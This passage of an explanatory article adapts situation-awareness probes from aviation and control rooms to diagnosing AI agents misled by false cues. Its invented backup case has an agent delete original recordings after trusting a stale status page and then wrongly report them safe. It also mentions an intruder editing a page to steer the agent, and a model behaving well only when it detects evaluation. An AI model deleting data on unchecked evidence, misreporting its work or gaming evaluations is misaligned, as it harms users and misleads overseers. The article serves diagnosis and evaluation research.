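# Using situation awareness measurement to diagnose why AI agents act on false cues

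## Situation awareness, agents and false cues

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's current knowledge of what is happening around them that is relevant to their task. Military aircrew used the term first. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted it in the 1980s and have since applied it to airliners, power plants, operating theatres and cars. They also developed ways to measure it. The best known is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze a simulator and ask the pilot questions about the flight.

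These methods may have a new use with AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software. It runs commands, opens pages, reads the results and chooses what to do next. If the results are false, the agent can do damage while following its instructions, and investigators will want to know why. The agent may have misread the screen, read it correctly but trusted it too much, or had the contrary evidence in its records all along. One common approach is to give the finished transcript to a second language model and ask where the run went wrong. The human-factors approach would be to question the agent during the task and compare its answers with the facts.

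### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published the most widely used definition of SA in 1988 and restated it in Garland and Endsley's conference volume, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The definition has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and Level 3 is projecting what they will do next.

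Suppose a pilot is steering around thunderstorms using a weather map on a cockpit display. At Level 1, she sees a storm cell ahead on the map and reads her position and speed. At Level 2, she works out that the cell lies across her planned route and that the gap to its right is wide enough to fly through. At Level 3, she judges whether the gap will still be there in ten minutes. The higher levels build on the lower ones, so wrong information at Level 1 can lead to a wrong forecast even when her reasoning is sound.

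ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar* describes an alert in which the NTSB, the US accident investigator, warned pilots about such maps. The display's age indicator shows when the service provider assembled the image from several ground radars, not when the radars observed the weather. The NTSB cited two fatal accidents in which the indicator marked images as one minute old when the conditions they showed were as much as five to eight minutes out of date. AOPA, a pilots' association, attributes the discrepancy to delays in detecting and delivering the radar data and to the interval between composite images. A storm moving at 40 knots covers more than five nautical miles in eight minutes, so a pilot could read the display correctly and still fly into the storm.

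In Endsley's account, the levels are connected by the operator's mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that grows with experience. A pilot uses it to decide where to look, to combine several readings without overloading her memory, and to forecast, since she can project a storm's movement only if she has some idea of how storms move. The model also shapes her expectations, and people tend to see what they expect.

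Evaluators judge a person's SA against ground truth, the actual state of the simulation or environment. This is easy in a flight simulator, because the computer stores the position of every aircraft and cloud. But ground truth can be an unfair standard. In the same volume, Richard Pew of the research company BBN distinguished the ideal awareness that experts could define, even after the event, from the awareness that a crew could practically have obtained with its instruments. If the obtainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the problem is the display design, whereas if the crew's actual awareness falls short of the obtainable, the problem is their skill or training. On this scheme the weather map is mainly a design problem, although a pilot who had learned what the age indicator measures could have allowed for the delay.

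### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works. Its basic cycle is common to agents in general. The harness, which is the program around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note of the current folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list some files. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the model's reasoning, the request and the output to the prompt, then sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model gives a final answer. The full record of observations, reasoning text and actions is called the agent's trajectory.

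The model therefore gets information about the computer only from what the harness reports in the prompt. Codex resends the history with each request, so an investigator who has kept the prompts has nearly everything the model had to go on at a given step. Investigators cannot get such a complete record for a pilot. The model's reasoning is harder to inspect because Codex keeps it only as a readable summary and an encrypted version for the server's use.

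The history also mixes outdated information with current information. When the current folder changes partway through a run, Codex leaves the old note in place and appends a new one, because altering earlier text would make the next request take more computation to process. The model then has to work out from the order of the entries which note still holds. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history passes a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. Details from early in the run may be lost in the process.

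Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents in much the same way, as models using tools in a loop, and says it is crucial for them to gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, for example from tool results. This usage makes sense in programming, where running the code is a better guide to whether it works than the model's own assessment. It causes trouble for diagnosis because a tool result is a cue, a piece of evidence about the environment that can be wrong. In human factors, ground truth is the actual state that the cue is supposed to indicate.

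### The backup case

In an invented example, an engineer asks an agent to free space on a server by deleting a folder of original recordings, provided that a complete backup exists. At step 3, the agent opens the backup program's log to find out where the copies go. One of the log's roughly two hundred lines shows that last night's backup failed partway through. The agent finds the destination and carries on with other preparations. At step 9, it opens a status page showing "Backup complete". The page is undated and describes last week's backup, which did finish, but last night's run had overwritten that copy before it failed. At step 10, the agent deletes the originals, and at step 11 it tells the engineer that the recordings are safe and the space is free.

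The status page is a false cue, which is something the environment shows an agent that misstates the true situation. The agent could have known better by Pew's standard, because the log line was in its history. Without that line, careful reading would not have revealed the failure, although a cautious agent might still have looked inside the backup folder before deleting anything.

The page now shows step 9 as complete, but no complete backup exists. The question of what status the page shows therefore has a different right answer from the question of whether a complete backup exists. The answer to one is usually a good guide to the other, which is why people can run machinery by reading instruments, but a false cue makes the two answers differ.

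The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced such a split in March 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes while cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators also had evidence that the valve was open, because the drain pipe reached 285°F and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe normally ran hot because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the high reading to leftover heat. Charles Billings of Ohio State University warns in Garland and Endsley's volume that operators come to rely on systems that usually work, and that their expectations may lead them to attribute new symptoms to a familiar cause.

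Suppose an evaluator asks an agent only whether a complete backup exists, and scores the answer against ground truth. Two agents could wrongly answer "yes" for different reasons. One misread a page that correctly showed "Backup failed", taking its answer from the row for another server. The other correctly read "Backup complete" on a page that was wrong, and trusted it. A clearer page would probably help the first agent but not the second, which needs to check the page against the log or, better, against the backup itself.

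Asking both questions distinguishes an agent that misread a cue from one that read it correctly but wrongly trusted it. In the backup case, where the page shows "complete" but the backup has failed, the possible answers are as follows.

| Status the agent reports from the page | Whether it thinks a complete backup exists | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | It read the page correctly and trusted it |
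| Complete | No | It read the page correctly and rejected it |
| Failed | Yes | It misread the page and took its belief from somewhere else |
| Failed | No | It misread the page and is right about the backup anyway |

An agent that misread the page as "failed" would get full marks from an evaluator who scored only its belief about the backup. So scoring against ground truth alone can hide a reading error, as well as confuse it with something else.

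### Kinds of false cue and points of failure

How a cue came to be false matters because it determines what could have exposed it.

| Kind | What has gone wrong | A version of the backup case | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | The cue was true once and the state has changed | The page describes last week's backup | A date, or a newer record |
| Corrupted | A fault has garbled or replaced the information | The status program crashes and prints "complete" by default | A repeated query, or a separate check of the files |
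| Deceptive | Somebody made the cue in order to mislead | An intruder edits the page so that the agent will destroy the recordings | A source that the intruder does not control |
| Misread | The cue is accurate and the reader takes it for something else | "Complete" refers to another server | A second look at the label |

A misread cue is not strictly false, because nothing in the environment is misstated. It belongs in the table because the resulting action can look the same from outside. Anthropic's engineers met a mild example while building a coding agent. After the agent had moved to a different folder, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which are addresses that depend on the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to always require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Kinds can also combine, as when a pilot looking at the stale weather image also misreads its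 accurate age indicator as the age of the weather.

The agent's own failure can occur at any of Endsley's levels, or outside them. The simplest possibility is that the agent never noticed the log line. The line was certainly in the prompt, so "never noticed" here means that it had no effect on the agent's later answers and actions.

A failure of understanding is harder to criticize. The agent may have noticed that the backup failed, then seen "Backup complete" on a page it opened later and concluded that somebody had rerun the job. Preferring the newest entry is usually right when a history contains many outdated ones. It fails here only because the page the agent read last did not contain the latest information.

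Or the agent may know that no backup exists but wrongly predict what deletion will do. For example, it might expect the server to keep deleted files for a month when the server erases them immediately.

Finally, the agent may know that the backup failed and that deletion is permanent, but delete the recordings anyway because it gives more weight to the instruction to free space. This is a failure of decision, which better SA would not fix. Endsley insisted on separating SA from decision making, citing a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of cases involved poor decisions by crews who appeared to have adequate SA. Nobody had questioned those crews at the moment of decision, so we can't be sure their SA was adequate, but the figure is large enough that we can't simply assume a bad action came from a false belief.

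A false belief also doesn't always produce a bad outcome. Endsley gives the example of a disoriented pilot, who is more likely to crash at low altitude than at high altitude. Similarly, an agent that deletes files because it wrongly believes the backup exists does no lasting harm if the server keeps deleted files for a month. Anyone who studies only disasters will miss this agent, although its understanding of the situation is just as wrong.

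### The other "situational awareness"

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means something different from SA in human factors. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for an AI system's capacity to recognise its own nature, understand its training and deployment, and reason strategically about its circumstances. They also divide it into levels. The lowest of the five is recognising that it is an AI, and the higher ones are telling an evaluation from real use, understanding how it was trained, reasoning about what its outputs will mean for its own future, and predicting its own behaviour. None of these levels concerns the state of the system's task, such as whether a backup has finished. Human-factors researchers generally want operators to have more SA, whereas Sahoo and colleagues regard the higher levels of their scale as a danger, because a model that knows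 it is under evaluation could behave well only for the evaluators.

The wording alone does not show which concept a writer means. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "situational awareness" to mean accurately representing the external environment and anticipating its future states, which is close to Endsley's meaning. It classifies a system's knowledge of its own identity and limitations as "self-awareness".

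The two concepts do overlap in one case. An agent in a test might conclude that the server is a mock-up with no real recordings on it. It could then delete the folder despite knowing that the backup had failed, because it thinks nothing is at stake. Its trajectory might look much like that of an agent that had simply trusted a stale page.

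## How situation awareness probes work and are scored

A probe is a question about the current situation that a researcher asks someone during a task. Techniques differ in whether the person can still see the displays while answering, and in whether the researcher counts the correct answers, times them or studies the pattern of errors. All of them depend on asking the right questions, so researchers do most of the work before the simulation starts.

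### Finding out what to ask

The usual starting point is goal-directed task analysis, which *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends for military testing. An analyst interviews people who know the job and draws up a hierarchy of the operator's goals, the decisions under each goal, and the information each decision requires. The analyst then sorts the information by Endsley's levels. To keep aircraft apart, for example, an air traffic controller needs to know where each aircraft is (Level 1) and whether any two courses will cross (Level 3).

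In the backup case, the goal is to free space without losing the recordings, and the main decision is whether the folder is safe to delete. An analyst might write these questions for the moment just before the deletion, assuming the server erases files immediately.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What status does the backup page show? | Complete |
| 1 | What result does the log give for last night's backup? | Failed partway |
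| 2 | Does a complete backup of the recordings exist? | No |
| 3 | If you delete the folder now, could anyone recover the recordings tomorrow? | No |

Probes should cover facts that change during the task. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, a study of nurses who sort emergency patients by urgency, left out fixed knowledge such as policies and guidelines. The researchers drafted 35 questions, dropped five after a pilot, and cut three more after three experts rated the rest for relevance.

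This preparation takes a lot of time and effort. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 SA measures and found that a proper task analysis needs observation, interviews and long access to several experts. The probes cover only what the analysis includes, so if the analyst of the backup task leaves out the log, the probes won't show that the agent overlooked it.

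### A SAGAT session

Endsley gives detailed instructions for SAGAT in her chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume. In practice sessions, the experimenter halts the simulator until participants are used to the questions, which usually takes three to five halts. The experimenter tells participants to do their job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.

The real trial then runs uninterrupted for at least three to five minutes so that participants can build a picture of the situation. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays so that nobody can look anything up. If several people share the simulation, they all stop together and answer without talking to each other.

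There is rarely time to ask every question on the list, so a computer picks some at random. Endsley's main reason for choosing at random is that people shift their attention towards whatever they expect to be tested on, which raises their scores on that topic and may lower their awareness of everything else. A carefully chosen question can also act as a hint. A pilot asked about an aircraft she has not noticed will look for it when the flight resumes. Participants therefore answer questions that seem unimportant as well as those that seem urgent.

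Participants should also guess when they are unsure, and there is no penalty for a wrong guess. Endsley wants the answers to include the default assumptions that experienced people use to make decisions. This is reasonable for her purpose, but a SAGAT answer alone can't show whether the person saw something or assumed it. An operator who never opened the backup log might still answer that last night's backup finished, because backups usually do.

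The form of the questions varies with the job. In the air traffic version described in *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, the controller starts each freeze by marking every aircraft's position on an empty map of the sector. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms as SACRI, which they describe in Garland and Endsley's volume. SACRI has 105 questions, which cover trends in 35 plant measurements across three time frames. For the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, the questions ask how the level has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes. At each freeze, a computer picks 12 questions, and the operators turn away from the displays to answer them.

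The experimenter scores the answers by comparing them with the values that the simulator stored at the moment of the freeze. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band, such as 10 miles per hour either side of the true groundspeed. The computer may have no value for a question about meaning or the future, in which case an expert who can see all the information supplies the correct answer. The experimenter marks a question wrong if the participant skipped it, and does not score questions that the computer did not pick.

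After a set time, the simulation resumes whether or not the participants have finished. Endsley used stops of up to two minutes and found that people could still recall the situation five minutes into a freeze. She advises leaving at least a minute between stops, and reports no ill effects from up to three stops in a 15-minute trial. Other researchers have disputed that stops are always harmless.

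The result is a rate for each question, such as how often pilots using a new display knew their groundspeed. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per question are enough to compare two designs. Someone investigating a single accident has only one answer per question, and a single wrong answer may be a slip.

Many researchers use SAGAT more loosely than Endsley recommends. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions on paper at six preset points, each after a section of the flight test. In *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, trainees in trauma care answered 17 questions at stops in minutes 3, 7 and 11. Endsley warns that people work out a regular schedule and prepare for the stops, although this is less likely when each person goes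 through the scenario only once. Both teams also added the answers into a single total. A total is convenient for comparing groups, but a diagnosis needs the separate answers, because the total gives the same mark to someone who misread an instrument and someone who read it correctly but made a bad forecast.

### Asking while the displays stay on

SAGAT penalises people for not remembering things they could look up. An air traffic controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to find it on the screen. Psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) to address this. The displays stay visible and the task continues during questioning, and the main measure is how long a correct answer takes. Someone with a good picture of the situation should either know the answer already or know where to look for it.

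In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had 12 air traffic control instructors each work through comparable half-hour scenarios on a radar simulator, with SAGAT in one and SPAM in another. Each scenario included six questions with two possible answers each. Three were about the present, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", and three were about the future, such as whether two named flights would come into conflict.

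In the SAGAT scenario, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the instructor turned from the radar screen to the laptop to answer. In the SPAM scenario, the instructor's telephone rang while the traffic kept moving. Once the instructor picked up, an experimenter read out the question and started a timer. Durso and colleagues found that the instructors took almost 10 seconds to answer the phone and then about four seconds to answer the question. The time to pick up is used as a measure of workload, since a slow pick-up suggests that the person is busy. A slow answer to the question suggests poor SA.

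The instructors got most of the SPAM questions right and did worse on the SAGAT ones, as one would expect, since they had to answer those from memory. Because they made so few errors on SPAM, most of the information in its results comes from the response times. A slow response is harder to interpret than a wrong answer, because the person may not know the answer, may be cautious or may have a cluttered screen.

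False cues also cause a problem for SPAM's response-time score, which uses only the times of correct answers. If a page wrongly shows "Backup complete", an operator can quickly and confidently report that a backup exists. The score would exclude this error, so an investigator would have to look at the wrong answers separately.

Green and colleagues describe a form of SPAM in which a signal shows that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when the workload allows. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, developed SASHA, which combines SPAM-style questions with a ten-question form at the end. Such real-time probes can work where freezing is impossible. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, name the need for freezes as a limit on SAGAT's use in real settings. But Salmon and colleagues doubt that real-time probes are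 much less intrusive, since the person still has to stop and answer. They add that a question can direct attention to the thing it asks about, and with the displays on, the person can act on that hint immediately. If a researcher asks whether last night's backup finished, the operator may open the log for the first time, answer correctly and cancel the deletion.

### Self-ratings

The simplest method is to ask people to rate their own situation awareness. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants usually rate ten aspects of a task from 1 to 7 after finishing it. These include how familiar and how complex the situation was, how good the information was, and how much mental capacity they had to spare. A shorter version has three ratings, covering the demand on their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. SART is cheap,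 and researchers can use it for almost any job without a task analysis.

People who rate their own situation awareness can't report what they don't know they have missed. An operator who has trusted a stale status page, for example, has no reason to give a low rating. Endsley wrote in 1995, in a passage quoted in *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, that a self-rating "most likely conveys a measure of subject's confidence level". People who fill in the form at the end also know how the task turned out, and may rate their awareness by the result.

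Two of SART's three short ratings concern attention, so critics also argue that it largely measures workload. The third, understanding, may not be very precise either. Durso's instructors rated "understanding" and "situational awareness" separately, and the two ratings correlated at 0.88, which suggests that the instructors saw little difference between them. Confidence is still worth recording, because a person who is wrong and certain will behave differently from one who is wrong and doubtful. But it has to be compared with what the person knows.

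### Judging statements true or false

In Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA), participants mark statements true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. Researchers can present the statements during a freeze, alongside the task or after it. *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a version for military headquarters, with statements such as "A column of enemy tanks is now leaving the city". *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of the theory and scoring.

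The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people detect a faint signal in noise. Here a true statement is the signal and a false one is the noise. Each can be judged true or false, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Statement | Participant accepts it | Participant rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Hit | Miss |
| False | False alarm | Correct rejection |

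Edgar and colleagues base this use of the theory on a model of how people build a picture of a situation. In the model, each item of information has a "representation strength", roughly how true it seems to the person. They suggest that fast, unconscious mental processes set this strength. The person accepts items whose strength exceeds a threshold and rejects the rest.

True items tend to be stronger than false ones, but the two ranges overlap. Inattention or disbelief can weaken a true item, while misinformation, misreading or expectation can strengthen a false one. In the backup case, the true item "last night's backup failed" is weak because of an overlooked log line, and the false item "a complete backup exists" is strong because of the stale page. For some people, the false items can even be generally stronger than the true ones.

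QASA produces three scores. Actual SA measures discrimination, or how well the person tells true statements from false ones. Acceptance bias is the tendency to accept or reject statements whether or not they are true. Despite the name, a positive score means a tendency to reject and a negative score a tendency to accept. Perceived SA is the person's average confidence.

### Two people with the same accuracy

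The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d prime"), and the standard measure of bias is c. If the strengths of the true items and the false items form two bell curves of the same width, d′ is how far the true items' peak lies above the false items' peak. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, which is positive when the threshold is on the true items' side. Both are measured in standard deviations.

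The hit rate H is the proportion of true statements the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of false ones. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. From the positions of the peaks and the threshold, z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting and adding these equations gives the two formulas:

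d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In an invented example, A and B each judge 20 true and 20 false statements about the same situation.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 18 of 20 (H = 0.90) | 8 of 20 (H = 0.40) |
| False statements accepted | 12 of 20 (F = 0.60) | 2 of 20 (F = 0.10) |
| Correct answers | 26 of 40 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 |
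| c | −½(1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77 | −½(−0.25 − 1.28) = +0.77 |

A and B are equally accurate and equally good at telling true from false, but A is credulous and B is sceptical. A false status page would probably fool A. B would be more likely to doubt it, but B also rejected 12 of the 20 true statements, so it would doubt many accurate pages too.

Their accuracy is equal only because half the statements were true. If they kept the same rates on 30 true and 10 false statements, A would score 78% and B 53%. With 10 true and 30 false, the scores would be reversed. True statements are easier to write, so a careless evaluator could write too many of them and conclude that A knew more than B.

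McGuinness found a similar case in a multinational military exercise in February 2003. Players in five countries worked together online on a fictional crisis and judged five statements every two hours. Over two weeks, 45 of them each judged at least 100 statements. All five national teams got about 71% right. One team accepted 81% of the true statements, against an average of 68% for the others, which made it look better informed. But it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team, and its d′ was no better than theirs. By the formula above, its rates give a c of about −0.38, about half as far from neutral as A's.

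That team was also the least confident of the five. McGuinness had told players to guess when they did not know an answer and to mark their confidence in it as very low, so some of the team's apparent credulity may have been a habit of guessing "true". He leaves open whether bias in these tests reflects a lasting trait, a reaction to recent events or something specific to true-or-false questions. A negative c alone is therefore not enough to conclude that someone trusts instruments too readily.

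A misleading display can also change c without changing the person's threshold. Suppose a faulty display convinces the sceptical B that six more of the false statements are true. B's false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40, which equals the hit rate, so discrimination falls to zero and c drops from +0.77 to +0.25. B looks much less sceptical, although only the evidence has changed. Edgar and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms, separating bias, which measures how much a person accepts, from the threshold itself. An evaluator who plants a false cue therefore needs a comparison run without it, or enough statements that the cue does not affect, to learn how readily the person normally accepts statements.

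### Measures for small samples

Edgar and colleagues use the name QUASA when the scores are d′ and a related measure of bias, as in McGuinness's exercise. They generally prefer QASA, which uses non-parametric measures meant to avoid assumptions about the shape of the curves. They mainly doubt the assumption behind d′ that the curves are equally wide, since earlier research suggests that the curves are often bell-shaped but their widths seldom match.

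Researchers can't ask hundreds of questions without disrupting the task, and a single answer can change d′ sharply when there are few of them. If A had accepted 19 true statements instead of 18, A's d′ would have risen from 1.03 to 1.39. If A had accepted all 20, it would have been infinite. Edgar and colleagues consider 20 statements per scenario the absolute minimum for QASA, because with fewer a handful of answers can dominate the scores.

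Their preferred measures are A′ for discrimination and B″ for bias. When H is greater than F, the formulas are:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A′ runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means pure guessing. B″ runs from −1 to +1. In the example, A and B both have an A′ of 0.77, but B″ is −0.45 for A and +0.45 for B. A nineteenth hit would raise A's A′ only to 0.81, and a twentieth to 0.85.

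Edgar and colleagues concede that no truly non-parametric measure seems to exist yet. A′ is accurate only when the real relation between hits and false alarms is close to the simplified one used in its formula. B″ is undefined for a person who makes no errors, and it is zero for a person who is guessing, whatever their bias.

### Writing the statements

A false statement has to be wrong by a sensible amount. If a pilot should know her height to within 50 metres, Edgar and colleagues suggest a false statement that is 51 metres out. They also word statements positively, so that accepting one means accepting a piece of information. McGuinness points out that adding "not" to a true statement often gives the answer away. Before his exercise, he asked people who knew nothing about the scenario to guess from the wording which statements were true, and he rewrote the statements that contained clues.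 A German analyst checked that non-native speakers would understand the statements, and an intelligence specialist checked that they mattered.

Edgar and colleagues show how to remove poor test statements, using a simulated factory fire. A senior British fire officer wrote 42 statements, including "The factory had an asbestos roof", and recorded what could follow from getting each one wrong. Firefighters who were wrong about the roof might breathe in asbestos or rule out a usable way of fighting the fire. Two other firefighters rated how important each statement was, and 35 took the test. The researchers then removed ten statements that the raters disagreed on or considered unimportant.

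They removed one more statement because only about 10% of the firefighters judged it correctly, when guessing would give 50%. It described the amount of storage as "small", and the firefighters probably understood that word differently. Dropping it was sensible, but research on false cues shouldn't automatically drop every statement that nearly everyone misjudges. If a status page misleads nearly everyone, nearly everyone will also misjudge the statement about the backup, and that statement will be the most informative one in the set.

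The fire test also shows how much a total score depends on the choice of statements. Its internal consistency, a measure of how far people who do well on some items also do well on others, was effectively zero (−0.01), so knowing one thing about the fire didn't predict whether a firefighter knew another. Edgar and colleagues leave open whether SA probes ought to correlate. If they don't, a score of 70% measures knowledge of those particular statements and can't safely be treated as a measure of awareness of the fire as a whole.

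### A test with a hidden change

Edgar and colleagues tested whether QASA could track a loss of SA by causing one at a known moment. They showed 64 people a series of 104 abstract images and asked them to judge, for each image, whether the statement "This slide represents a member of the target category" was true. The category was a pair of features, such as three lines and the colour red, which participants had to work out from feedback. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. After 52 images, the researchers changed the category without telling them, which made the previously correct rule false.

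The researchers calculated the scores over 20 images at a time, moving forward four images at each step, and put them on a scale from −100 to +100. They excluded 19 people whose actual SA had not reached 50 before the change, because they had little SA to lose. Among the other 45, actual SA climbed steadily and then fell when the category changed. Confidence also fell, but slightly later, and bias moved towards rejecting.

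Twenty-nine participants then returned to a tendency to accept and generally recovered their SA, while 14 went on rejecting and generally did not. The researchers left out two others who ended with no bias either way. Over the last 20 images, the groups differed in actual SA (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance) but not in confidence (p = 0.53). Those who had failed to learn the new rule were about as sure of their answers as those who had learned it, which is a good reason to measure knowledge and confidence separately.

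The experiment is fair evidence that the scores can detect a loss of SA. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that accepting more information helped people recover, because they chose the groups after looking at the data and defined them by bias over the same 20 images on which they then compared SA. They also did not correct for running several tests. In a second experiment, participants learned which people in street photographs counted as a threat, and the rule again changed halfway through. The groups' final SA did not differ significantly (p = 0.29).

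## Tests of the probes in aviation, control rooms and driving

Researchers have tested SAGAT and SPAM far more often than QASA. They have mostly studied whether the questions disturb the task, whether questions asked during a freeze test memory rather than awareness, whether scores change when SA should change, and whether people with higher scores perform better. Much of the evidence favours SAGAT, but Endsley, who developed it, compiled much of that evidence, and other researchers dispute how she did so.

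Most of the figures here come from two reviews. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) combined 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and similar methods. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews, including Endsley's. Together, those 14 reviews covered 38 measurement tools and at least 477 studies.

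### Whether the questions disturb the task

If stopping a simulator changes how a pilot flies afterwards, the researcher is no longer studying normal flying. Endsley tested for this in one of two experiments she published in *Human Factors* in 1995, and found that the interruptions did not affect participants' behaviour during the trial. She therefore holds that up to three stops in 15 minutes do no harm.

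One such experiment is weak evidence, because a finding of no difference may mean that the stops were harmless or that there were too few participants to reveal the harm. The later studies are more persuasive as a group. Moens and colleagues report that in Endsley's meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from SAGAT to performance or workload found any. Six of the 15 SPAM studies found harm, which is the source of Endsley's 40% figure for SPAM.

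If freezes were as harmful as SPAM questions, so that each SAGAT study had a 40% chance of detecting the harm, the chance that 11 independent studies would all miss it would be 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. Some studies that found harm may not have been published, but SAGAT probably disturbs performance less than SPAM does.

The difference between the two procedures makes this plausible. While an air traffic controller answers a SPAM question, the aircraft keep moving, and she has to catch up afterwards. A SAGAT freeze stops the simulation, so she has nothing to catch up on. In some versions of SPAM she can put the question off until she is less busy, but Endsley objects that this biases the sample towards her SA in quiet moments.

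Other reviewers are less sure that freezes are harmless. One review that Moens and colleagues examined cites a construction study in which SPAM was the less intrusive method, and another warns that freezes may alter SA itself. Moens and colleagues think the reviewers disagree partly because they mean different things by "intrusive". Some consider only performance and workload, while others also consider changes to what the person knows, or the fact that real work can't be stopped.

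The bigger worry for diagnosis is that the questions may change what the person knows. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two critics of SAGAT, argued in the 1990s that a question can remind the person of a fact they weren't using and make it seem more relevant. A pilot might fly equally well with and without the stops but understand the situation differently after them. Comparing performance can't rule this out, and Moens and colleagues say researchers still need to study it.

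Unlike SPAM, SAGAT both pauses the task and blanks the displays, so simply comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters. Researchers therefore varied pausing and blanking separately in an experiment with simulated air traffic, and found that both affected SA and workload. Making the displays harder to consult worsened answers about particular aircraft more than answers about the scenario in general. The researchers took this as support for the idea that operators leave details on the screen and remember only what they need.

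### Memory or awareness

If operators do rely on the screen for details, that supports the objection behind SPAM, that a freeze penalises people for not memorising what they can look up. Endsley's finding that recall lasts well into a freeze comes from her other 1995 experiment, from which she concluded that SAGAT is not limited by human memory.

This is good evidence that memories do not fade during the freeze, but it doesn't answer the objection. A controller who never memorised an aircraft's speed will fail the question after ten seconds and again after five minutes, so her score will be steady but too low.

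Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998), in *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness*, measured what air traffic controllers remember. They tested 11 instructors at the US aviation authority's academy, who had averaged 14 years as fully qualified controllers. Each handled two half-hour scenarios, with about 15 aircraft on the screen at a time. The researchers paused each scenario three times and turned the controller away from the radar.

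The controllers first marked the aircraft on an empty map, as in the air traffic version of SAGAT. The researchers then gave them a map showing every aircraft with its call sign, and asked about the altitude and speed of chosen pairs. The controllers marked positions for about 80% of the aircraft, with an average error of 9.6 nautical miles, or less than three centimetres on the radar screen. They gave the exact altitude 56.5% of the time but the exact speed only 20.6% of the time, and did little or no better than chance on speed.

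Experienced controllers therefore could not recite the speeds of most of the aircraft they were handling. The same pattern was stronger in an earlier study that Gronlund and colleagues describe, in which three controllers recalled more than 90% of the aircraft but only 6% of the ground speeds.

Gronlund and colleagues also varied how much each aircraft mattered. Some pairs were about two minutes from coming too close, some were about ten minutes away, and some would never conflict. The controllers remembered every aircraft's position about equally well, but they remembered the flight data of the important aircraft better, particularly the exact altitude. The researchers suggest that controllers use position to decide which aircraft could become a problem, and then learn the altitudes of those aircraft.

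On that account, a controller can safely forget the altitude of an aircraft that will never meet another, and an evaluator who gives every aircraft equal weight will underrate a controller who concentrates on the aircraft that might conflict. A controller may also remember that one aircraft is above another without remembering either altitude, and that is enough to keep them apart. Gronlund and colleagues declined to say what controllers *should* remember, because they had no measure of performance precise enough to determine it.

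Endsley responds that the task analysis should remove unimportant questions and that the tolerance bands should forgive small errors. In Endsley's meta-analysis, SAGAT scores were also unrelated to working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. If SAGAT were mainly a memory test, people with better memories should score higher. This is a fair answer to the claim that SAGAT measures memory capacity, but it doesn't address the case of the controller who could have remembered the airspeeds and chose not to.

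A wrong answer in a freeze may mean that the person never took in the fact, or that she knew where to find it instead of remembering it. A SPAM question on the same subject can help distinguish these cases. A researcher who has time for only one method should at least avoid questions about details that competent people routinely look up.

### Registering a real difference

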